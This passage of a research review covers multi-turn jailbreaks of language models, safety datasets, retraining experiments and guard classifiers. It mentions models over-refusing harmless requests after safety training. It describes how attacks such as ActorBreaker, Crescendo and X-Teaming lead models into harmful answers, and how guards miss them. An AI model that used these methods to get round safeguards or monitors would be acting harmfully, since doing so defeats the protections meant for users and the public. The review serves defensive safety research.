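The dialogue format may still make an attack more effective. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), the same content worked better as a simulated dialogue than as one long message, and both worked better than a direct request. The long message was already a strong attack, which suggests that much of the effect came from the content.

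*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) also isolates the effect of structure, by giving single-turn and multi-turn attacks the same meaning. In a 2024 post about a related study he co-wrote, Ingebretsen reported that some models resisted an attack only when it came in a single message, while others resisted it only when it was split over several. Extra tries can't easily explain the second group. If more turns only meant more tries, a model that withstood several messages should also have withstood one.

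To measure how much the conversation contributes, researchers could give three attackers the same requests, the same judges and ten messages each. The first would start a new conversation for each message, rewording the request based on the previous reply. The second would reword requests in the same way but stay in one conversation, and the third would escalate gradually within one conversation. If they succeeded on 50%, 55% and 67% of requests (invented figures), adaptive retrying would account for most of the third attacker's success. Keeping earlier refusals in the conversation would add five percentage points, and escalation would add another twelve.

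Until someone runs such a comparison, the evidence suggests that models do have a conversational weakness, but a smaller one than many reported success rates imply. Crescendo's results on GPT-4o held up with few attempts and strict judging, and the matched experiments by Li and colleagues found a benefit from organizing an attack across turns. There is much less evidence for a weakness specific to long conversations, because many attacks still work after half of their messages are removed or all of them are condensed into one.

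If two or three messages are often enough to jailbreak a model, safety data may be missing short dialogues rather than the long exchanges Xu and colleagues have in mind.

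## Do safety datasets lack long dialogues, and does adding them help?

Researchers can test Xu and colleagues' explanation of why multi-turn attacks work by checking whether safety datasets consist mostly of short, single exchanges, and by adding long dialogues to see whether the attacks then succeed less often.

### What public safety datasets contain

*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ActorBreaker, agrees with Xu and colleagues that safety datasets focus mainly on single questions and answers, and it cites two examples.

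The safety dataset BeaverTails has 333,000 question-answer pairs, according to *Defensive M2S* (2026). *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) used 8,000 of its prompts. The prompts averaged 16 tokens, and the longest was 139.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF fits the description "mostly single-turn" less well, because many of its examples contain several short exchanges between a person and an AI assistant. Two more recent datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildJailbreak, pair single prompts with answers. The description therefore seems fair for the public data as a whole, but a model trained on all of it would have seen some dialogue.

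Since 2024, several teams have built multi-turn safety datasets to fill the gap. The table compares some of them with older single-turn sets. The figures come from Ren and colleagues, *Defensive M2S*, *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset | Content | Examples | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Text | 333,000 | 1 |
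| SafeMTData | Text | 1,680 | 5.08 |
| XGuard-Train | Text | 30,000 | 5.10 |
| SPA-VL | Text and images | 100,788 | 1 |
| BeaverTails-V | Text and images | 30,000 | 1 |
| InterSafe-V | Text and images | 11,770 | 4 |
| STEER-SFT | Text and images | 12,934 | 6.23 |
| STEER-RL | Text and images | 2,000 | 7.28 |

In this selection, single exchanges outnumber dialogues by about eight to one. The dialogues are also short. Almost half of those in STEER-SFT have seven or more turns, but none has more than ten. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, however, safety was still declining around the fiftieth reply.

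The dialogues are short because most of them come from automated attacks, which tend to end quickly. X-Teaming, the attack that Rahman and colleagues used to generate XGuard-Train, needed about four turns to succeed. Its successful dialogues averaged between 1,600 and 5,300 tokens, depending on the target model. The attacker trained in *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) became less effective after five turns. Datasets built this way can supply the short dialogues that safety training lacks, but not the very long conversations in which OpenAI saw ChatGPT's safeguards weaken.

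These counts don't show what the leading developers train on. Developers don't publish their safety data, even for open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, so outsiders can't check the claim for most of the models that Xu and colleagues tested. OpenAI's 2026 account of teaching ChatGPT to use earlier signs of harmful intent suggests that its training now includes some multi-turn material, but the company hasn't said how much.

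### Harmless questions about harmful subjects

Ren and colleagues define the gap in safety data by the subjects it leaves out rather than by dialogue length. During pretraining, a model learns how a harmful subject relates to many harmless ones, such as the people, books, organizations and laws connected with it. Safety training teaches the model to refuse requests for the harmful content itself but covers few questions about these related subjects. For example, the life of a notorious bomber is an ordinary topic in pretraining data, and nothing in the safety data marks a question about it as a possible first step towards bomb-making.

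They call this a *natural distribution shift*, meaning that the prompts differ from the safety data but are normal text. In a *malicious distribution shift*, an attacker deliberately alters a harmful request, for instance with a cipher or an invented scenario. A developer can train a model to be suspicious of ciphers with little effect on ordinary users, but the same suspicion of questions about crime and history would affect the many people who ask them innocently.

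ActorBreaker uses such questions to approach a harmful request. It succeeded on 78% of HarmBench requests on average across six models, compared with 51% for ReNeLLM, the best single-turn attack in the comparison, and 49% for Crescendo. On OpenAI's o1-preview it succeeded on 60%, and no other attack exceeded 14%. A request counted as a success if any one of three dialogues worked, which may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues later measured much lower rates under stricter conditions.

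Ren and colleagues also tested whether the dialogues depend on the target model. GPT-4o wrote both sides of each conversation in advance, predicting the target's replies, and the researchers sent only the questions to the target. They expected this to work because models trained on similar web text should answer the same question in similar ways. Across five models, the prepared dialogues succeeded 72.7% of the time. When the attacker could revise its questions after a refusal or a confused reply, the success rate was 81.2%.

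Of the five targets, GPT-4o was the easiest to attack with prepared dialogues. Without it, the prepared dialogues still average about 71%. This helps interpret the transfer test by Xu and colleagues, in which ActorBreaker's success fell from 61% to 31% when its dialogues were reused on other models. If adaptation adds only about nine points, reuse probably explains less of that fall than the choice of target models or other differences between the tests.

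The attack didn't always need a long dialogue. With at most two questions, it succeeded on 67% of requests to Llama-3-8B and 74% of requests to Llama-3-70B, and allowing up to five added only about 12 percentage points for each model. The success rate rose more on GPT-4o (from 51% to 84.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 41.5% to 78.5%).

These results show that related questions can lead to harmful answers on many models, but not how rare such questions are in the models' safety data, which Ren and colleagues couldn't examine. In one of their examples, o1-preview mentioned OpenAI's content policies in its reasoning and then planned an answer anyway, so failing to recognize the subject can't be the whole explanation. Retraining a model on the missing examples is a more direct test.

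### Retraining Llama-3 on dialogues

To build SafeMTData, Ren and colleagues started from 600 harmful requests, removing any that overlapped with HarmBench. They ran ActorBreaker against a DeepSeek model, kept the dialogues in which the attack succeeded, and had a judge find the first harmful reply in each. They replaced that reply with a refusal and left the earlier replies unchanged, so the data show a model when to answer and when to stop. For every safety example, they added two ordinary ones to preserve the model's general abilities.

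They then compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's representations of harmful answers. Before retraining, ActorBreaker jailbroke the model on 78% of requests. The table shows ActorBreaker's success rate afterwards.

| Training method | Single-turn safety data | Multi-turn safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Not reported | 32% |
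| Circuit breakers | 28% | 16.5% |

Both the data and the training method mattered. With circuit breakers, switching from single-turn to multi-turn data cut the attack success rate by 11.5 points, or about two-fifths. With multi-turn data, switching from ordinary fine-tuning to circuit breakers cut it by 15.5 points, or almost half. The rates are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that each comes from 200 requests. If so, both differences are too large to attribute to chance, but the four-point difference between 32% and 28% could be due to chance.

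Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogues reduced ActorBreaker's success by 46 points, but the experiment didn't test whether fine-tuning on an equal amount of single-turn data would have achieved part of that. Circuit breakers reduced it by 50 points without any dialogues, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail mainly because their safety data lacks dialogues. Bullwinkel and colleagues, however, found that single-turn circuit breakers on the same base model hardly reduced Crescendo's success. The defence may work better against ActorBreaker because that attack tends to end in a more recognizable harmful answer, or the results may differ because of the judges and the number of tries.

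A second comparison shows how little data the improvement needed and how much it weakened other abilities. GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests short programming tasks, MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench scores the quality of conversation out of ten.

| Safety examples in fine-tuning | ActorBreaker success | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
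| None | 78% | 77.9 | 58.5 | 66.5 | 6.61 |
| 500 | 34% | 75.5 | 55.5 | 66.8 | 6.1 |
| 1,680 | 32% | 73.3 | 52.4 | 66.9 | 6.0 |

The first 500 examples produced nearly all of the safety gain. Adding 1,180 more from the same attack reduced its success rate by only another two points, and lowered the mathematics score by about two points and the programming score by about three. Ren and colleagues tested their retrained models only with ActorBreaker, the attack that had generated the data, so a model could have done well by learning to recognize patterns specific to that attack.

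### Does the protection extend to other attacks?

Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on SafeMTData and tested three multi-turn attacks on the model before and after. ActorBreaker's success rate fell from 79% to 21%. Crescendo's fell from 60% to 12%, although Crescendo had not contributed to the data. But X-Teaming's rose from 85.5% to 91.8%, so the training gave no protection against it.

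X-Teaming plans many different approaches to each request and revises its messages when the target becomes less cooperative, so its attempts are more numerous and more varied than ActorBreaker's. Rahman and colleagues also chose its settings by testing them on the retrained model, which makes the result less favourable to SafeMTData than an untuned attack would have been. On a smaller set of requests to that model, X-Teaming succeeded on 19.5% with a limit of two turns and 92.7% with eight.

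To make a broader dataset, they ran X-Teaming on 10,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak and again replaced harmful replies with refusals. The resulting dataset, XGuard-Train, has about 18 times as many dialogues as SafeMTData. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on general instruction data alone, with SafeMTData added, or with 14,000 XGuard-Train dialogues added. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

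| Model | Attack | General data only | With SafeMTData | With XGuard-Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | ActorBreaker | 21.4 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | X-Teaming | 79.2 | 77.4 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ActorBreaker | 44.0 | 8.9 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | X-Teaming | 80.5 | 49.1 | 22.6 |

Each dataset worked best against the attack that had produced it. On Qwen, the datasets gave almost no protection against the other attack. SafeMTData lowered X-Teaming's success rate by less than two points, and XGuard-Train lowered ActorBreaker's by about three. On Llama, each dataset also helped considerably against the other attack. Rahman and colleagues suggest that SafeMTData fits a model too closely to ActorBreaker, but the Qwen results suggest that their own dataset, XGuard-Train, has a similar but milder problem.

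The lower X-Teaming figures for Llama also depend on how many plans and turns the attacker can use. Rahman and colleagues give 49.1% and 22.6% in their discussion, but their table lists 93.7% and 52.2% for the same two retrained models when the attack could use 50 plans per request and ten turns. Training on dialogues still helped under these settings, at least with XGuard-Train, but the attacker could jailbreak the model on more than half of the requests.

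Neither dataset improved single-turn safety much. On Qwen, direct harmful requests succeeded 10% of the time without the added dialogues and 13% with XGuard-Train. The loss of general ability varied widely. Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 70% to 63% with XGuard-Train and to 33% with SafeMTData, while Llama lost no more than two points with either dataset.

A fixed dataset can't include attacks that adapt to what the model learns from it. Guo and colleagues therefore trained an attacker and a target together for three rounds. In each round, the attacker held dialogues of up to five turns with the target, and both models then learned from the results. The target also trained on 1,000 harmless prompts for every 600 attack goals.

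Their training method judges a reply by where the conversation ends up. At some turn, the target writes two alternative replies, r and r′. The researchers continue the dialogue from each and score the two endings for safety and helpfulness, giving rewards R and R′. If q(r) is the probability of a reply under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one, training minimizes

[(1/η)(log q(r) − log q(r′)) − (R − R′)]²,

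where η controls how far the model may move in one round. Suppose r leads to an ending worth 0.9, r′ leads to one worth 0.2, and η is 1. The loss is zero when log q(r) − log q(r′) = 0.7, which means that r has become about twice as likely relative to r′ as it was before (e⁰·⁷ ≈ 2). A reply that looks harmless but makes a later harmful answer more likely will lose out, even though nothing in it would trigger a penalty by itself.

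On Zephyr-7B, a model with weak safety training, three rounds of training reduced the success rate of the researchers' own attacker from 74.5% to 23.5%. Two attacks that were not used in training also succeeded less often. ActorBreaker's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and that of RedQueen, in which the user claims to be trying to prevent the harm, fell from 57.5% to 19.5%. Harmful answers to BeaverTails prompts fell from 24.5% to 11.5%, which suggests that training on dialogues also made the model safer on single questions.

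The two unfamiliar attacks were not very different from the familiar ones, however. Guo and colleagues built their attacker's first examples by sorting published multi-turn attacks into types, including splitting up a request, playing a role and reversing the stated purpose. RedQueen relies on the last of these. A harder test would leave one type out of training and then attack with it. Even so, the protection was broader than SafeMTData's on Qwen, and the model lost little helpfulness. Its MT-Bench score stayed at about 6.8, and its AlpacaEval result fell by less than one point.

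### Does single-turn training carry over to dialogue?

Hu and colleagues tested this directly on vision-language models, which take both images and text. For their tests, they converted existing single-turn benchmarks into dialogues of up to ten turns that open safely and introduce the risk later. The table compares the share of safe results for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL after training on dialogues and after training with the three single-turn methods that most improved single-turn safety.

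| Safety training | 3B, single-turn | 3B, dialogue | 7B, single-turn | 7B, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 48.3 | 12.6 | 56.2 | 24.7 |
| TIS (single-turn) | 73.2 | 26.9 | 82.5 | 36.7 |
| SPA-VL (single-turn) | 73.5 | 23.8 | 77.1 | 37.3 |
| SaFeR-VLM (single-turn) | 72.0 | 32.4 | 74.5 | 55.2 |
| Dialogues, fine-tuning only | 79.9 | 41.6 | 83.6 | 50.3 |
| Dialogues, full SaFeR-Steer method | 81.8 | 55.6 | 87.9 | 64.9 |

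On the 3B model, the pass rate for TIS, one of the single-turn methods, fell from 73% on single replies to 27% on dialogues. Hu and colleagues describe these methods as collapsing in dialogue, but the untrained model's pass rate fell by a similar amount, and the two tests have different pass marks. A single reply passed if it got the top safety score, while a dialogue had to average close to the top score across all its turns.

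TIS added 25 points over the untrained model on single prompts and 14 on dialogues, so part of the benefit carried over to dialogues. On the 7B model, SaFeR-VLM did better on dialogues than fine-tuning on dialogues did, despite its single-turn training. A better training method can apparently make up for some of the missing dialogue data, as circuit breakers did for Llama-3.

Another experiment by Hu and colleagues nearly supplies the condition missing from the comparison by Ren and colleagues. They trained the 3B model with the same methods on either single-turn or multi-turn data, then tested it on dialogues. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the safety score from 12.6% to 21.8% with single-turn data and to 41.6% with multi-turn data. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the single-turn model's score to 17.1% but raised the multi-turn model's score to 55.5%.

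This is the strongest evidence here that dialogues themselves help. However, a STEER-SFT dialogue contains about six replies and a single exchange contains one, so with equal numbers of examples, the multi-turn model would have learned from about six times as many replies. The training and test dialogues also came from the same process, so the test would favour a model that had picked up their style.

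The reinforcement learning in SaFeR-Steer has a model play the attacker and adjust each message to the target's last reply. It scores a whole dialogue by combining the worst turn with the average. If m is the lowest reward at any turn and a is the average, the total is

R = λm + (1 − λ)a,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 on nine turns and 0 on a tenth. The average alone is 0.9, which would make the failure look minor. With λ = 0.5 the total is 0.45. Removing this rule cost about four points of safety in dialogue. Leaving out the initial fine-tuning on dialogues cost 31, so the examples contributed far more than the scoring rule.

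The safety scores measure more than harm. The judge scored each reply from −3 to 3, but a refusal with no explanation got only 0, and a refusal that lectured the user got 2. A model could therefore refuse every harmful request and still fail. Some of the difference between the methods may come from how politely the models refused.

A further analysis avoids this problem by estimating how long a model lasts before its first failure, as Salmani and Lewis recommended. The Kaplan–Meier method, borrowed from medical statistics, multiplies together the shares of dialogues that survive each turn. If dᵢ dialogues fail at turn i out of nᵢ still running, the estimated share that survives to turn t is

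S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ).

If 10 of 100 dialogues fail at the first turn, another 10 end safely after that turn, and 8 of the remaining 80 fail at the second, the estimated probability of getting through both turns without a failure is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Dialogues that end early without a failure still count for the turns they lasted.

An estimated 9% of dialogues with the original model reached the tenth turn without a failure, compared with 80% after SaFeR-Steer training. Only replies with a negative score counted as failures here, so plain refusals did not. The training therefore improved safety and did not just change the model's tone.

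The best test of generalization used SafeMT, a benchmark made by another team. The table gives attack success rates on the 3B model at different dialogue lengths.

| Turns | Original model (%) | After SaFeR-Steer (%) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.55 | 6.15 | 76% |
| 4 | 41.85 | 16.65 | 60% |
| 6 | 38.40 | 17.65 | 54% |
| 8 | 33.50 | 20.75 | 38% |

Training helped at every length but least in the longest dialogues, even though almost half of the fine-tuning examples had seven or more turns. If the pattern continued, the benefit at 20 or 50 turns could be small, but neither SafeMT nor the training data contains dialogues that long.

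Larger models also had the weakness. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's dialogue safety score was about 17% at first, lower than the 7B model's, and rose to about 66% after the full training. All the retraining experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones. Hu and colleagues' results also may not apply to models that read only text.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

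*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on single-turn jailbreaks, which cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%. But refusals of harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to at least 32%. The model seems to have learned to refuse jailbreak-like wording as well as harmful requests.

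Multi-turn data could also teach models to refuse harmless requests. If every training dialogue that moves from a crime's history to its methods ends in a refusal, a model may learn to refuse later questions about any crime. A novelist or a student would then get a few useful answers followed by a refusal. Ren and colleagues included ordinary dialogues in their training mix, but these may not prevent the problem if they are about unrelated subjects. Hu and colleagues went further by generating harmless dialogues from the same starting material as the harmful ones.

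The published tests don't show whether this happens. Ren and colleagues measured mathematics, programming, knowledge and conversation, but not over-refusal. Guo and colleagues used XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, along with harmful prompts for contrast, but their table and text disagree. The table for Zephyr-7B shows incorrect refusals falling from 28.3% to 23.1%, while the text reports that over-refusals increased by 5.62%. Rahman and colleagues also used XSTest, but they list it among the attack success rates, and it is unclear which kind of mistake their score counts.

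XSTest would not detect the problem because each of its prompts stands alone. Hu and colleagues scored helpfulness in dialogue, which rose from 27% to 70% on the 3B model. Since their dialogues open with safe questions, a model that refused everything would have scored badly. But the judge also counted a correct refusal as helpful, so the score doesn't measure how often the model refused a harmless question late in a conversation.

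Testing a model on pairs of dialogues with identical openings would measure this directly. One dialogue in each pair would end with a harmful request, and the other with a harmless question on the same subject. Suppose, with invented figures, that multi-turn training raises refusals of the harmful requests from 20% to 80%. If refusals of the harmless questions rise only from 5% to 10%, the model has learned to tell the two apart. If they rise to 60%, it has mostly learned to refuse based on the opening.

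## Does checking the whole conversation protect current models?

Instead of retraining a model on dialogues, a developer can add a second model, called a guard model, to look for harmful conversations. If multi-turn attacks work because no single message looks harmful, a guard that reads the whole dialogue should catch attacks that a check on the last message misses. In published tests, reading more of the conversation has helped some guards and hurt others.

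### How a guard model works

A guard is usually a language model fine-tuned to classify text instead of answering it. It takes a message, a reply or a whole conversation as input and produces a label such as "unsafe", or a score that the developer compares with a threshold. The system can then refuse the request, cut off the reply or attach a warning to the user's message.

A second check helps most when it catches the attacks that the first one misses. Suppose a model resists 80% of attacks and a guard catches 80%. If their failures are independent, 4% of attacks get past both (0.2 × 0.2), but if the same gradual dialogues get past both, the figure is 20%.

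Reading the full history gives the guard more evidence but takes more computation. In a conversation of ten exchanges with 300 tokens each, checking every exchange once means processing 3,000 tokens. Rereading everything after each exchange means processing 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 16,500 tokens. Storing earlier computations avoids most of that repetition. The guard also adds delay if it has to finish before the user sees any of the reply.

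False alarms are a bigger problem than their rate suggests, because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are attacks, and a guard catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless conversations. Repeated checks make this worse. If each of 20 turns had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless conversations would be flagged at least once.

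### A guard that learns from dialogues

*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six guards that all read the full conversation, including STREAM, which the researchers had trained to reason about a user's intent across turns.

Its training data came from 2,177 dialogues in which attacks such as ActorBreaker and Chain of Attack targeted GPT-4 models. Human annotators, who knew the attacker's goal from the start, marked the turns that showed harmful intent, sorted them into 37 categories, and rated their severity from 0 to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning to explain each human label, and the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the results.

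When STREAM detects a risk, it adds a warning to the user's message instead of blocking it, and the target model can still answer or refuse. The other guards worked the same way in these tests. The table gives attack success rates on GPT-4.1 in percent, with accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test in the last column.

| Guard | Crescendo | ActorBreaker | X-Teaming | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
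| None | 88 | 62 | 100 | 83.3 | 91.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 64 | 36 | 98 | 66.0 | 91.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76 | 58 | 98 | 77.3 | 91.1 |
| Omni-Moderation | 80 | 60 | 94 | 78.0 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82 | 60 | 96 | 79.3 | 91.2 |
| STREAM's base model, before fine-tuning | 82 | 58 | 98 | 79.3 | 90.4 |
| STREAM | 18 | 14 | 90 | 40.7 | 87.2 |

The last two rows come closest to a controlled test. Both guards started from the same model and read the same kind of input, but only the fine-tuned one helped much, so access to the whole conversation did little without training on what to look for.

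Even STREAM barely affected X-Teaming, which still succeeded on 90% of requests. Retraining Qwen on ActorBreaker dialogues left a similar gap, so guards may also learn the style of the attacks they are trained on. But STREAM did very well against Crescendo, which Kuo and colleagues don't name as a source of their dialogues.

On o4-mini, STREAM cut Crescendo's success rate only from 88% to 48%, and the average across the three attacks from 84.7% to about 55%. (The paper gives the second average as 58%, which doesn't match its figures for the individual attacks.) The guard only warns the model, so it's unclear from these results whether the guard missed more attacks or o4-mini ignored more warnings.

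Kuo and colleagues didn't measure false alarms directly. GPT-4.1's MMLU score fell by four points with STREAM, perhaps because some ordinary questions triggered warnings. The success rates are all multiples of two, which suggests that each attack was tested on 50 requests, so differences of a few points between the weaker guards mean little.

### Giving the guard less to read

*Defensive M2S* tested whether a guard could work from a shortened version of the conversation. The method discards the model's replies and puts the user's messages into a bulleted list, a numbered list or a block of code. This cut the average conversation from about 3,200 tokens to between 173 and 288, depending on the format.

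It also made training much cheaper. Suppose a user message has U tokens, a reply has R, and a conversation has n turns. Training a guard on every partial conversation, from the first turn alone to the full dialogue, takes

(U + R) × n(n + 1)/2 tokens.

With ten turns and 100 tokens per message, that is 11,000 tokens. Generating the missing replies takes another 10,000, because the model has to process the conversation again before each one. The compressed version needs nU = 1,000. On the 779 training dialogues, the total fell from 15.7 million tokens to 169,000. However, much of the saving comes from training on each conversation once. In the ten-turn example, a guard trained once on a complete dialogue that already had replies would need 2,000 tokens.

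The main test used 2,037 multi-turn attacks from the SafeDialBench benchmark. The table shows the percentage of these attacks that each guard caught, averaged over three training runs.

| Guard | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |

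The paper's main result is Qwen3Guard's rise from 54.9% to 93.8%. For the other two guards, every compressed format did worse than the full conversation. Qwen3Guard caught only about a third of the attacks when the same messages were numbered instead of bulleted. Such a large drop from a change in punctuation suggests that it hasn't learned to recognize harmful intent.

These figures also leave out false alarms, so a guard that flagged every conversation would score 100%. In a smaller test that included 93 harmless dialogues, Llama Guard caught 98% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless dialogues when it read the bulleted lists. But the same method caught only 24% of attacks in the larger benchmark, so the smaller test is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar attacks.

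Compression also removes evidence that a guard may need. In some of the Crescendo dialogues that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, the model's own earlier replies helped make the final answer look harmless. A guard that reads only the user's messages can't detect that the model has begun to comply.

### When more context hides the signal

More text can also make a detector worse, as *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* found when it adapted one called GradSafe. GradSafe pairs a prompt with an agreeable reply and calculates the gradient for that reply. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a new prompt by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient for known harmful prompts.

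The detector was designed for single prompts. To use it on conversations, the researchers scored windows of one to seven consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They also tried scoring all the user's messages together. They tested the detector on 537 attacks written by people and 2,000 real conversations of similar length from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

On Llama 3.1 8B, scoring one message at a time worked best, with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for windows of three messages and 0.74 for all user messages together. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the WildChat conversations, the detector caught 51% of attacks when it scored single messages but only 32% when it scored all user messages together. Scoring single messages also worked better in conversations with seven or more user turns.

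The researchers attribute this to dilution. Suppose gradients had only two numbers, the harmful direction was (1, 0), and each message added its own gradient. A suspicious message with gradient (3, 1) would score 0.95 alone. Adding two harmless messages with gradients of (0, 3) each would bring the total to (3, 7) and lower the score to 0.39, because the harmless messages outweigh the harmful component, which is still 3.

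But dilution doesn't explain everything. On Qwen2.5-7B the result reversed, and checking all messages together scored slightly higher than checking single ones (AUROC 0.59 versus 0.56), though neither was much better than chance. In a small pilot, building the harmful direction from multi-turn attacks didn't help either.

On 149 successful Crescendo attacks, the detector's AUROC was 0.50 when it read single messages and 0.32 when it read all of the user's messages. The second figure means that the attacks usually looked less harmful to it than ordinary conversations. The attack messages were formal and polite, while real users are sometimes emotional or discuss sensitive subjects. The harmful content appeared mostly in the model's replies, which the detector never read. Llama Guard 3, also given only the user's messages, did even worse, with an AUROC between 0.14 and 0.19. The experiment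 shows the limits of reading only the user's side, and a guard that also reads the replies could do better.

A threshold chosen on synthetic dialogues also failed on real ones. With three-message windows, it flagged 9% of the harmless synthetic dialogues but 91% of the real WildChat conversations. Some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak attempts but were counted as harmless, though that is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

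### Anthropic's classifiers

Developers of leading models can train guards on far more data and pay people to attack them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guards that Anthropic built to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes example requests and answers for each kind. The team then adds translations, paraphrases and automatically generated attacks, including multi-turn ones, and fine-tunes two classifiers on the results.

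One classifier reads the input, and the other reads only the output, updating its estimate after every token so that it can stop a reply midway without delaying the start. In automated tests on chemical weapons, a model with both classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of training, compared with 14% for a model with neither. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

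An output classifier that isn't given the request may misjudge a reply whose meaning depends on that request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier", which judges each part of a reply together with the conversation that led to it. They later added first-stage checks that use less compute. The table compares the systems. An attack counts as a serious bypass if it drew out answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

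| System | Relative computing cost | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

Judging the whole exchange roughly halved the rates of both serious bypasses and refusals, but used 50% more computation. This is the best support here for the prediction that context helps, though the evidence on bypasses is thin. Red-teamers found 13 serious bypasses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 on the new one. At the older rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. The two systems also guarded different Claude models. The attacks weren't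 limited to gradual dialogues, so the comparison doesn't show how much context helps against gradual dialogues in particular.

The final system gets its low cost from a linear probe, which reads activations that the guarded model has already computed. The probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those conversations, the system combines the two scores:

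z = 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score).

Training such a probe raises the same difficulty as detecting a multi-turn attack. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently. Two conversations can share an opening and end differently, so penalizing the probe equally at every token would teach it to be suspicious of the opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the penalty towards the tokens that look most harmful. If zₜ is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, the weight is

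wₜ = exp(zₜ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_T)).

If three positions score −2, −2 and 3, the third gets about 98.7% of the weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and still learn from the ending. This weighting addresses the kind of dilution that hurt GradSafe and may also have hurt the Gemini probe that averaged its scores over all tokens.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts. None of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, experts outside the bounty programme found such attacks against the earlier two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The classifiers cover only these weapons, so they don't protect against dialogues that lead to fraud or self-harm.

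Even when a guard refuses only 0.05% of all traffic, the rate can be much higher for people who work in a guarded field. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Guards can be very effective against an attack their developers already know. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles a new technique.

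### The model and the safeguards around it

A leading model can resist a multi-turn attack because the model itself refuses or because a safeguard outside it intervenes. OpenAI tested the two separately for GPT-6 Astra, starting with the model alone. In its multi-turn test, automated attackers read each answer and adjusted their approach. If the attackers get n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is demanding because even a small chance of failure on each attempt adds up over many attempts.

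Astra did better on this test than earlier OpenAI models. The attackers were quite different from those OpenAI had used in training, so Astra probably didn't improve just by becoming familiar with particular attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In biology, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most serious requests, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 1.1% to 2.2%. These figures are also for the model without its guards.

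During deployment, OpenAI adds two layers of checks for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. Fast classifiers first identify messages on these subjects. A reasoning model then checks the responses and blocks any that break the rules. For some higher-risk uses, classifiers that read Astra's activations can also pause a reply while another check runs.

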